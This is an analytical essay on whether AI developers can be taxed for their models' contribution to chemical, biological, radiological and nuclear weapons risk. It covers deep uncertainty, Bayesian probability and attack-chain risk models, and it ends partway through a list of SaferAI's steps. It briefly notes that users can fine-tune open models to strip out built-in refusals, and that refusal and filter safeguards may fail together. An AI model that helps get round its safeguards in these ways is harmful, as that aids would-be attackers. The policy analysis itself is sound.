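# Pricing AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risk under deep uncertainty

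## The proposal to charge AI developers for weapons risk

*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025), published in *Arms Control Today* in April 2025, proposes taxing AI developers for the help their products might give to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. (A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can find technical material and explain it to people with no training, a few of whom may want to kill large numbers of people. Pan, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, and Cheng, then a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism studies, modeled the tax on climate policy. Some governments charge power plants for their carbon emissions, and the tax would similarly charge developers whose models make an attack more likely.

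Some developers were looking into the danger before the proposal appeared. Pan and Cheng note that OpenAI reported in March 2023 on how its GPT-4 model might help people acquire such weapons. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly called for laws to stop people using AI to create bioweapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, report that several leading labs have added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. These labs have not measured the risk, however, and a tax would need some kind of measurement.

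### Why arms-control verification fits badly

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material stays in civil use, and its inspectors can weigh uranium and review camera footage from storage sites. For a while, it seemed that AI could be monitored in a similar way. Only very rich companies could train a strong model, and users reached it through the company's own data centres, so the company could see what people asked, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

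Pan and Cheng think that DeepSeek, a Chinese model that was cheap to train and free to download, ended this. They write that the detection of misuse "has gone out the window". A user can run such a model on local hardware, where nobody else sees the questions or can check what the user does with the answers. The user can also fine-tune the model (train it further to change its behaviour) and so remove the refusals its developer built in.

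Some advocates of control would count chips instead, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones and a single firm supplies its critical machines. However, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China. Even a perfect count of chips would provide little information about a model already on thousands of private computers.

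The argument is much weaker for models that a company keeps on its own servers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted public access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking abilities. A developer cannot do this once it has given a model away.

Pan and Cheng also doubt that the existing institutions could do the job. The treaty reviews and disarmament conferences are in gridlock or move only by consensus, few of the diplomats know much about AI, and the IAEA has no mandate to monitor models that private groups might use. When these bodies discuss AI, they mostly discuss its military uses. That was still largely true in December 2025, when the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI and passed a second text on AI in the military domain, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions,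 Decisions of Its First Committee*. Private misuse has begun to get some attention. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament research institute is starting an initiative on armed groups that misuse AI.

### What Pan and Cheng propose

The main proposal is a global tax on AI developers and consumers, which would depend on a model's evaluated potential to contribute to CBRN risks. A developer could lower its tax by building in safeguards or by keeping its most dangerous models away from the public. Pan and Cheng favour this partly because it gives the work of reducing risk to the party that knows the model best. Governments could spend the revenue on the extra monitoring and counterproliferation (detecting and stopping weapons programmes) needed to keep the public as safe as it was before.

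Developers could also earn offsets. In climate policy, an offset is a tradable certificate for cutting carbon somewhere else, such as by planting a forest. An AI developer would earn credit by paying for nonproliferation research or by building tools for practitioners, such as software that reviews surveillance footage from nuclear sites or picks out suspicious orders among millions of trade records. Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* makes a related proposal for tax credits for safety research and penalties for developers that do not comply.

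Pan and Cheng borrow their approach to enforcement across borders from the economist William Nordhaus, who argued in 2015 that modest trade penalties on outsiders could hold a climate coalition together. Responsible developers would form a club with tax credits and free trade in semiconductor hardware. Careless companies would face moderate export controls, and careless countries would face tariffs.

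The proposal would rest legally on Security Council Resolution 1540, which already obliges every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring such weapons. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty extends to AI. They also ask the General Assembly to set up a group of governmental experts to define the harms and benefits, study whether anyone can price them, and monitor the effect on poorer countries' access to the technology. The Assembly appointed an AI panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. However, the panel's 40 members assess the science of AI in general rather than these questions. Pan has since joined Herzog and colleagues in calling for a standing forum where developers and weapons experts decide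 together which new capabilities need limits.

Open models complicate the tax as well as verification. A developer that gives its model away has no sale to tax, and it may be based in a country outside the club. It can restrict access only before release, so the charge would have to apply then, based on an evaluation that any user could make obsolete by fine-tuning the model the following week. The plan therefore depends more on the trade penalties than their place in the article suggests.

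The AI taxes now under debate in the United States also differ greatly from this proposal. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists a Senate bill for a one-time tax on AI companies' stock, a roadmap for a fund to support workers and infrastructure, and a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use. An advantage of taxing electricity is that utilities already measure its use.

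Pan and Cheng concede that the effects of AI on CBRN security are not fully understood and "may not be amenable to deterministic quantification", meaning that the harm may not be expressible as one exact figure. They hold that the reasons for an economic approach still stand, and they suggest that the expert group look for ways of "evaluating, if not quantifying" what each model contributes. A ranking of models from safer to more dangerous might be enough to decide who pays more, but it would not determine how much.

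### What a price would have to measure

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller and that the price leaves out. The English economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, with factory smoke among his examples. Suppose a factory earns $50 from one more tonne of steel, and the smoke from that tonne costs the neighbours $80 in medicine and laundry. Without intervention, the factory makes the steel and society is $30 worse off overall. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others, here $80 a tonne. This factory would stop rather than pay it. A factory that earns $200 on the same tonne would pay the tax and continue, which is the right result because its steel is worth more than the damage. If a $10 filter would remove the smoke, either owner would buy it without being ordered to. Pan and Cheng hope that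 AI developers facing a similar charge would adopt safeguards for the same reason.

Smoke arrives every day, but an attack may never happen, so the tax would have to be based on the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a town might face a 1-in-100 chance each year of a fire that costs $100 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of an explosion that costs $10 billion. The fire contributes $1 million a year to the expected loss and the explosion $10 million, for a total of $11 million. In most years the town loses nothing. Most of the expected loss comes from the explosion, which hardly any residents will ever see, and a small error in estimating its probability changes the total a lot.

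An AI developer should not pay for all of the weapons risk, since people attacked each other with poisons and germs long before chatbots existed. The baseline risk is the risk that would exist without the AI system in question. Uplift is the increase that AI causes in an actor's chance of success or in the harm done. If a new system tripled the chance of the explosion to 3 in 1,000, the expected loss would rise from $11 million to $31 million, and the tax would be the $20 million difference.

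For a weapons attack the calculation needs four quantities: how often people attempt one, how often an attempt succeeds, how much harm a success does, and how much AI changes each of these. In symbols,

expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success,

worked out once with the AI system and once without it, and the tax is the gap between the two results. Because the terms multiply, so do the changes. A model that doubled the number of attempts and also doubled the chance of success would make the expected loss four times as large.

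Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made an estimate of this kind for epidemics started deliberately by lone attackers or very small groups. He assumed a future AI that taught laboratory skills and helped with planning, with no further safeguards. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and he valued the additional 12,000 at roughly $100 billion. A Pigouvian tax on harm of this size would not be the "moderate" tax that Pan and Cheng describe, one that would not hold back innovation. But the 14,000 is the central estimate in a range from 1,200 to 305,000. The six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who reviewed the work agreed on the 2,000 but put the second figure at 8,000, which would halve the tax.

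Carbon dioxide is far easier to tax than weapons risk. A power plant's operator can calculate its emissions from the coal it burned. Economists dispute how much damage each tonne does, but not how many tonnes were emitted. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) names three measurable quantities that a government could tax in AI: the electricity that data centres use, their carbon emissions, and the number of calculations a company performs. None of them tracks weapons risk, because a company can spend enormous amounts of computation on a video generator that is no use for making weapons. AI's contribution to an attack that has not happened cannot be metered. Even after an attack, an investigator would have to work out what the attacker could have done without AI, using a search engine and textbooks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds reasons particular to biology: the data are uncertain,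 conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and never written down. All of this makes uplift hard to quantify and a credible baseline hard to set.

The harm from carbon emissions also adds up in a way that the risk from AI models does not. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that a thousand motorists do a thousand times the harm of one, so each can pay the same rate. But the first company to train a model at a new level of ability adds a good deal of risk, while a company that later trains a similar or weaker one adds less. The commenter was discussing human extinction, but the point also applies to weapons, because once a capable open model is on the internet, another of equal ability gives an attacker little extra help. Righetti's $100 billion figure applies to a level of ability, and the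 calculation does not divide it among the companies that reach that level.

### Zero or an invented number

One could respond that leaving the risk unpriced is worse. A company deciding whether to release a model compares what it will earn with what it will have to pay. A harm without a price is left out of that comparison, which has the same effect as measuring the harm at zero. According to Faivre and Cen, firms now keep the gains from the most advanced models, while the costs of catastrophic risk stay out of their release decisions. Zero is a strange figure to choose when the developers themselves warn of the danger. People who make this argument would start with a rough estimate and correct it later. They can add that critics can challenge an estimate more easily when its assumptions are stated. Righetti makes much the same case for his model, which lets readers see which premises the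 experts disagree about.

Others think an invented number does more damage than no number. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom accept that criminals and armed groups can do terrible damage with AI, but they distrust the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". Their objection is especially strong against a tax, because an estimate loses its research caveats when a statute turns it into a rate, and companies that pay the rate may feel that they have bought permission. A rate set too high also suppresses useful medicine and science without improving safety. Faivre and Cen favour taxing AI for several purposes, but they still class the capability, probability and expected harm of catastrophic risks as "inherently speculative". For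 the dangers of very large models, they suggest taxes on unusually high profits, which raise money but are not meant to match the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows in a formal model that Pigouvian taxes miss the best outcome when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

The case against zero is sound, but it shows only that the charge should be above zero, and one dollar per model would meet that requirement. A rough estimate can also be further from the truth than zero. If the real expected harm were $1 billion a year and the government charged $100 billion, charging nothing would have been the smaller mistake. Righetti's range is so wide that nobody can rule out an error of that size in either direction. The complaint about false precision applies much more to a single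 figure than to Righetti's work, which gives the whole range and offers a calculator where readers can enter their own assumptions. But a tax authority has to charge a specific amount, and the evidence does not determine which figure in the range it should choose.

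## Risk, uncertainty and events no one has listed

Righetti's range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year might narrow as data come in, as early measurements usually do, but that depends on what the estimators are missing. They may lack a record of similar cases, an agreed theory of why attacks fail, or a complete list of the things that could happen. More data would help much more with some of these gaps than with others.

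### Five states of knowledge

A safety officer can calculate an exact figure for how strong a hospital's sealed radiation source will be in ten years, because physicists have measured how fast the material decays. Pan and Cheng doubted that anyone could give an exact figure for AI's effect on weapons risk.

A known probability gives the odds of an event but not the outcome of any single case. Suppose a port has scanned a million harmless shipping containers for radioactive material and had 2,000 false alarms. The next harmless container then has about a 1-in-500 chance of setting off the detector. Nobody can tell which containers will set it off, but the port can work out how many inspectors to hire.

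The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), kept the word "risk" for odds that people can calculate, as with dice, or estimate from past statistics. This matters for prices because, as Knight pointed out, a business that knows the odds can turn its losses into a fixed cost. An insurer with 10,000 houses, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, expects about ten fires. If a house costs $300,000 to rebuild, each owner pays $300 plus a share of the insurer's expenses. The insurer can set this price without knowing which houses will burn.

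Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can form a group of similar cases. One example is whether a particular armed group will try to obtain a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. Everyone understands what the event would be, but there are too few similar groups to calculate how often it happens. Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was absolute. He wrote that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when grouped by almost any likeness, so an analyst could learn a little by pooling all the armed groups that have money and ambition.

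Robert Lempert, Warren Walker and other decision analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For example, two experts might assess an open AI model with extensive knowledge of biology. If one believes that most would-be attackers fail for lack of information and the other believes that they fail for lack of laboratory skill, the two would interpret the same test of the AI model differently and arrive at different taxes. They might also disagree about how much the AI model's help to medical research is worth.

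The British economists John Kay and Mervyn King described a worse position in their 2020 book *Radical Uncertainty*. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) take "radical uncertainty" to mean that people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events. Nobody can give a future example, since naming an event requires conceiving of it, but there are past examples. In 1930 no insurer could have listed a reactor meltdown, because scientists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. Knight had already acknowledged occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that he hardly counted the failure to foresee them as bad judgment.

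One tax calculation can involve several kinds of uncertainty. The number of attempts per year is mostly subject to Knightian uncertainty. AI's effect on the chance of success is deeply uncertain because experts disagree about what stops attackers. The formula omits any kind of attack that nobody has listed.

### Ellsberg's urn

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones, even when their best guess is the same. Daniel Ellsberg demonstrated this with coloured balls. In the version on Econport, an economics teaching site, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player picks a colour and wins $100 if a ball of that colour comes out.

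Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one. Of the 90 balls, 30 are red and anywhere from 0 to 60 are black. A bet that pays $100 if the ball is red is therefore worth $33.33 on average. Someone who prefers red for its better odds must think that fewer than 30 of the balls are black.

Now the player may bet on two colours at once, either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". Most people choose "black or yellow", which wins exactly 60 times in 90 and is worth $66.67. If b is the number of black balls, "red or yellow" wins 90 − b times in 90. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" for its better odds must think that 60 is more than 90 − b, which means that b is more than 30. This contradicts the earlier choice, which implied that b was less than 30.

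Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He argued that many people who choose this way are reasonable, not confused, and act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests. Suppose a player's best guess is 30 black and 30 yellow, but out of caution the player counts five fewer balls of whichever of these colours a bet depends on. A bet on black is then worth $27.78, against $33.33 for red, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth $61.11, against $66.67 for "black or yellow". The player therefore avoids the unknown odds both times. Economists call uncertainty about which probability is right "ambiguity", and have since built formal decision rules on this kind of caution.

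A tax set at the expected loss may therefore be lower than what people would pay for safety. Suppose one hazard has a known 1-in-100 chance of destroying a town's harbour, and another has a chance somewhere between zero and 1 in 50, with 1 in 100 as the best guess. The expected losses are equal, but many residents would probably pay more to remove the hazard with unknown odds. Ellsberg's bets involved winning $100, so applying his findings to catastrophic losses is a guess, though a plausible one.

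### The argument that nobody can give a probability

Some philosophers go further and argue that for modern AI there are no meaningful odds to state. The case that Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, make about general-purpose systems such as chatbots comes down to roughly this:

1. A meaningful probability needs either a well-understood mechanism, such as a fair die, or good data on similar cases.
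2. To estimate the risk from an AI system, someone must know what could go wrong, who would be exposed and how vulnerable those people are.
3. General-purpose systems can do tasks that nobody designed them for, so nobody can list all the misuses or all the people affected.
4. The systems are new, so there is little data even on the misuses that people can foresee.
5. Therefore nobody can give a meaningful probability of harm.

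Their example of a foreseeable misuse is malicious software. Once people know that a model can write code, they can guess that someone will use it for hacking, but it is unclear how anyone would quantify the risk before wide release.

Zanotti and colleagues wrote about everyday harms and set catastrophes aside. The point about open-ended uses is weaker for weapons. A chatbot may have millions of uses, but a weapons tax concerns only the few that bring someone closer to one of four kinds of weapon. The point about missing data is stronger, because years of public use have provided plenty of information about ordinary misuse and very little about mass killing.

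Carpenter and colleagues add a logical difficulty. An analyst who assigns probabilities has to divide 100% among separate events, and nobody can do this for events they cannot describe. They contrast AI with medicine. Regulators worried that a new drug will damage the liver already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they only have to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century of work on shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems to get that far.

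Calculating an expected loss requires both a probability and a damage figure for each outcome. An analyst can complete the list of probabilities by reserving, say, 5% for "something else", but nobody can say how much damage "something else" would do.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians reject the opening premise because they define a probability as a person's degree of belief, which doesn't require a die or a record of past cases. Around 1930, Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out how to measure such beliefs through bets.

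Suppose an official would pay 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if a biological attack happens within ten years. The official's probability of an attack is then 30%. If the same official would also pay 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if no attack happens, a bookmaker can sell both tickets for $1.10 and pay out $1 either way, so the official is certain to lose 10 cents. To avoid certain losses like this, the official's probabilities for the two outcomes must add up to 100%.

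Bayesians also argue that people who refuse to bet still act on implied odds. A government that will not spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion attack is acting as though the annual chance of the attack were below 1 in 1,000. Every level of a weapons tax, including zero, also implies odds, so they want the government to state its odds openly. Knight partly supported them, conceding that in a single case the difference between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty does not affect conduct, because people turn their opinion into a fraction anyway and treat it like any other chance.

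Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the fullest version in 1954. He showed that anyone whose preferences obey seven rules behaves as if they held one consistent set of probabilities. Under one of these rules, a choice between two bets should not depend on events in which both pay the same. Ellsberg designed his urn example to challenge this rule. If a yellow ball is drawn, bets on red and on black both pay nothing, while bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. So under the rule, someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Most people prefer red to black but choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

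Savage claimed that people would want to obey his rules after reflection, not that they always do obey them. Ellsberg answered that many thoughtful people reflect and still keep choices that break the rules. The dispute is largely about whether this counts against the rules or against the people. Even if it counts against the rules, much of the Bayesian case still holds, because Ellsberg showed only that a person's choices need not all fit a single set of odds. One choice still implies something about the odds, and a government whose programmes imply wildly different odds of the same attack is probably wasting money on some of them.

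### Numbers or ratings

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that ratings such as "low", "moderate" and "high" mix facts with the feelings and preferences of whoever assigns them, and do not let anyone compare risks rationally. Suppose a "moderate" accident has a 1-in-50 annual chance of killing 100 people, and an "unlikely but catastrophic" attack has a 1-in-5,000 annual chance of killing a million. A government that used these labels to avoid the problem could not tell from them where to spend its next safety dollar. The expected deaths, 2 a year for the accident and 200 for the attack, would at least give it a starting point for deciding.

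She is more worried about how ratings handle events that depend on each other. Suppose an AI company has two safeguards, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a separate filter that checks the answers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But perhaps whatever gets past the model also gets past the filter half the time. Both then fail together once in 200 attempts (1/100 × 1/2), which is fifty times as often. An assessor could truthfully rate each failure "unlikely" in both cases.

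Paté-Cornell accepts that statistics are often missing, and she uses Bayesian probability where they are. She distinguishes aleatory uncertainty, such as how a fair die will land, from epistemic uncertainty, such as whether the die is fair. Bayesian probability can cover both, while statistics mostly address the first. An analyst can also split an event that has never happened into parts that people know something about. For example, when civilian nuclear power plants were new, engineers used data from the reactors in US Navy submarines.

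Although she argues for numbers, she considers the expected loss too limited a summary for anyone who fears extremes more than averages. She wants decision-makers to see the chance that losses exceed each of several levels, which a tax rate does not show. She also accepts qualitative judgment in emergencies, and she warns that some experts "may not even know what they do not know".

The main weakness of the Bayesian position is that odds can be coherent and still carry no information. Coherence only means that a person's beliefs are consistent with each other. Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of a $10 billion attack at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. No bookmaker could offer either of them a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but a tax equal to the expected damage would be $100 million a year under the first estimate and $1 million under the second.

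Evidence should bring the two analysts' estimates together, as Bayesians usually answer, but it does so very slowly when events are rare. The estimates here differ a hundredfold. If an observer first gives each analyst a 50% chance of being right, and ten years then pass without an attack, the observer's view should barely change. The pessimist had given that outcome a 90.4% chance and the optimist a 99.9% chance, so by Bayes' rule the observer should now give the pessimist a 47.5% chance of being right.

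The Bayesians are right that a government cannot avoid acting on some odds, and Paté-Cornell is right that numbers make mistakes easier to find. But neither point is much help to a company that objects to its bill. The company can reasonably ask for the basis of the number. "It is the regulator's coherent opinion" is a poor answer, because the company may have an equally coherent estimate that is a hundred times lower.

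### Dark speculation

Paté-Cornell's method begins with a set of failure scenarios as complete as current knowledge allows, so it leaves out any event that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues propose a routine for finding such events. They sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but nobody has seen, and those that have happened. In their model, an event can move from unimagined to imagined to observed but never back, because they assume that people record everything and forget nothing.

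Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story of a catastrophe and that a separate group of underwriters (the people at insurance companies who decide what to charge for covering a risk) estimate how often such a catastrophe might happen and how much it would destroy. The agency would combine their estimates with estimates from real events, publish the result and write another story. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already does something similar when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack. Carpenter and colleagues hope to correct what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

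The mathematics comes from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each one causes a loss whose size is also random. The running total is called a compound Poisson process:

total loss so far = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The arrivals have no memory, so an attack last year makes another this year neither more nor less likely. The expected loss per year is the average rate multiplied by the average loss. If a catastrophe comes once in 50 years on average and costs $5 billion on average, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Actual years look nothing like that. If the losses follow an exponential distribution, a common textbook choice, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is $1 billion a year, ten times the expected loss.

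An analyst who relies on history alone divides the number of past catastrophes by the years on record to get the rate, then multiplies by their average cost. If there have been none, the expected loss comes out as zero, however dangerous the technology. Carpenter and colleagues add a term for imagined events:

expected loss = (observed rate × observed average loss) + (imagined rate × imagined average loss).

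Suppose observed events cause $50 million in expected losses a year. The underwriters think imagined events happen once in 200 years and cost $20 billion each. That adds $100 million a year, for a total of $150 million. In the model, the history-minded analyst casually picks up some of the imagined risk. If that share is 20%, the analyst's estimate is $70 million, which is $80 million short, and the analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. The advantage of speculating is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if the analyst learns quickly.

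This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and that the rival can never estimate the imagined events better than the speculators can. It also measures the rival's error against the speculators' own estimate, so the rival looks worse the more the speculators claim to have found. If the imagined events in the example really contribute $10 million a year instead of $100 million, the true total is $60 million. The speculators' estimate of $150 million is then wrong by $90 million, while the analyst who mostly ignored the imagined events is wrong by $10 million.

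### Whether scenarios inform or alarm

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They discuss "hyperanxious" underwriters whose inflated figures push a regulator into banning or delaying a technology, and they admit that scenario writers may favour dramatic or familiar events. They still maintain that biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. The example above shows why that is too strong. A longer list of possible events is an improvement, but bad estimates for the new entries can make the total less accurate.

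Probability estimates based on detailed stories may tend to be too high. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the early 1980s that people often judge a detailed story likelier than the plain event it contains. The story cannot be likelier, because every added detail must also be true. Carpenter and colleagues want their stories "thick" with causes and turning points, the kind of detail that makes a story persuasive. Their main protection is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, so that sceptical outsiders can give a frightening story a very low rate. This is sensible, but they assume the underwriters will be sceptical and do not test whether they are.

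Detailed scenarios can also lead to double counting. An attack on a named street corner on a named morning has practically no chance of happening, so underwriters will tend to price the wider class of attacks it represents. If two scenarios set in different cities each get the rate for the whole class, adding them counts the same risk twice. Paté-Cornell avoids this by working with classes of scenarios from the start, partly because there would otherwise be too many scenarios to manage. A tax authority would have another reason to be careful. Each new kind of catastrophe can only add to the total, so spending more on writing scenarios would raise the tax.

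The scenarios can be useful even if nobody believes the numbers. A good one includes a step at which somebody could have stopped the disaster, and a government can put a safeguard there without knowing the odds. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can read published scenarios too, and for biological or chemical weapons that may justify keeping many of them secret. A company would then pay a tax based partly on scenarios it is not allowed to see.

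A government could roughly check whether the underwriters exaggerate by using Knight's idea of grouping unlike cases. A single event with a stated rate of once in 200 years would take centuries to test. But a hundred separate events with that rate should produce about five catastrophes in ten years, and if the rates were right, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 100. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be good evidence that the stories had frightened the underwriters into overstating the rates. The check works only if the events are fairly independent. A hundred stories that all require the same future AI model would mostly come true together or not at all, so ten years without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence.

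## Modelling an attack as a chain of probabilities

An underwriter can guess how often a catastrophe will happen, or build up the rate from smaller events that people know more about. Probabilistic risk assessment takes the second approach. The analyst splits an accident or attack into events, gives each one a probability and combines them. An early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

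An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. As an invented example, suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the building around the reactor then leaks 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives one large release of radiation per million reactor-years.

A fault tree runs backward, from a failure to its causes. The emergency cooling might fail because both of its pumps fail or because the power goes out. If each pump fails 5% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.25% of the time. If the power goes out 0.75% of the time, the cooling fails almost exactly 1% of the time, which is the 1 in 100 used in the event tree. An engineer can work this out without having seen a meltdown, as long as there are records of pump failures and power cuts.

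In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. A reactor is also easier to assess than an AI model, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail.

Many analysts now prefer a Bayesian network, which shows events as points, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each event has a table of its probabilities under every combination of its causes. The network suits attacks because one cause, such as the attacker's skill, can affect several stages, and because the analyst can update the whole network when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.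 The tables also double in size with each yes-or-no cause added, so an event with ten such causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and for a weapons attack hardly any of them would come from data.

### Stages that multiply and routes that combine

The expected harm from a weapons attack is again attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates this separately for each pathway (one kind of attacker using one kind of attack), then adds up the increases in expected harm due to AI.

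The probability of success is usually the hardest term to estimate, so analysts break it into stages. If an attacker must get through every stage, the stage probabilities multiply. Five stages at 50% each give about a 3% chance of success overall.

This is correct only if each probability is the chance of passing that stage for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass 10% of the time. The average attacker has a 50% chance at the first stage, and an analyst who uses 50% for all five will again get 3%. But nearly all the attackers who reach the later stages are skilled, so the true figure is about 30%, almost ten times as high. Anterola and colleagues guard against this error in their model of biological attacks, which would give each level of attacker its own stage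 probabilities, but not in their stage figures for hacking.

Sometimes a stage has several routes through it, and any one will do. The attacker then fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent and route r works with probability p_r,

chance of passing the stage = 1 − ∏(1 − p_r),

where ∏ means "multiply together for all routes". With three routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1%. An analyst who has thought of only one route will enter 10%, and the estimate for the whole attack will be too low by a factor of 2.7. Anterola and colleagues make this point about biological attacks, where they think there may be several ways through two of the stages.

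Alternative routes also make safeguards less effective. Completely closing one of the three routes lowers the overall chance from 27.1% to 19%, so about 70% of the risk remains.

The formula can also overstate the risk. An attacker who lacks the skill for one route may lack it for all three, in which case having three routes is little better than having one. Trying one route may also rule out the others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats that case separately, using the example of a hacker who can smuggle data out over the network or through an insider but risks exposure by trying both.

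### How errors grow

Multiplying the factors in the formula compounds their errors. Suppose an estimate of annual harm has five factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success without AI, the amount by which AI raises that chance, and the harm per success. Suppose also that the value used for each factor is typically too high or too low by a factor of two. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, this is a standard deviation of 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

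If the errors are independent, some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the product's base-10 logarithm is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or about 1.1, either side of the median, which is a factor of about 13 in each direction.

If the errors all move together, they do not cancel at all. The standard deviation is then 0.3 × 5, or 1.5, and the 90% range extends about 290 times either side of the median. For a median estimate of $100 million a year, the results are:

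| | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range | $8 million to $1.3 billion | $340,000 to $29 billion |
| Average | $330 million | $39 billion |

The averages are above the median because an overestimate can add billions of dollars, while an underestimate can take away at most $100 million. If the errors are independent, the average is about 3.3 times the median. A Pigouvian tax should equal the average, so a government that used the analysts' median estimate would charge less than a third of the right amount.

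The $39 billion is too extreme to take literally, since the calculation allows the chance of success to go above 100%. But errors in estimates of AI risk are probably correlated to some degree. An analyst who overrates an AI model's help with one stage of an attack will tend to overrate it for the others. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model's abilities at different stages to rise together, but they note that most current risk models treat the factors as independent. Estimating the correlations would take a lot of work, because the number of pairs that might be linked grows from ten with five factors to forty-five with ten.

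Murray and colleagues see advantages in both detailed models and models with few factors. Experts find a narrow question easier to answer, and a detailed model shows which stage is holding attackers back. However, a detailed model leaves out routes that an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for without naming them. Two experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the parts, and the combined result may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

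### SaferAI's six steps

The six-step method from Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, is among the most developed for quantifying AI misuse.

1. The analysts choose scenarios. They combine lists of attackers, targets and methods, which for hacking gives 560 combinations, and keep a few that are plausible, common in the past or likely to change because of AI.
2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
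3. They estimate all of these without AI, using past incidents where they can.
4. They choose tests of AI ability that bear on each stage. A test is useful only if current models still fail a good part of it.
5. Specialists estimate how each number would change if attackers had a model that could pass the test up to a given level of difficulty. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so the analysts also try using language models as stand-in specialists.
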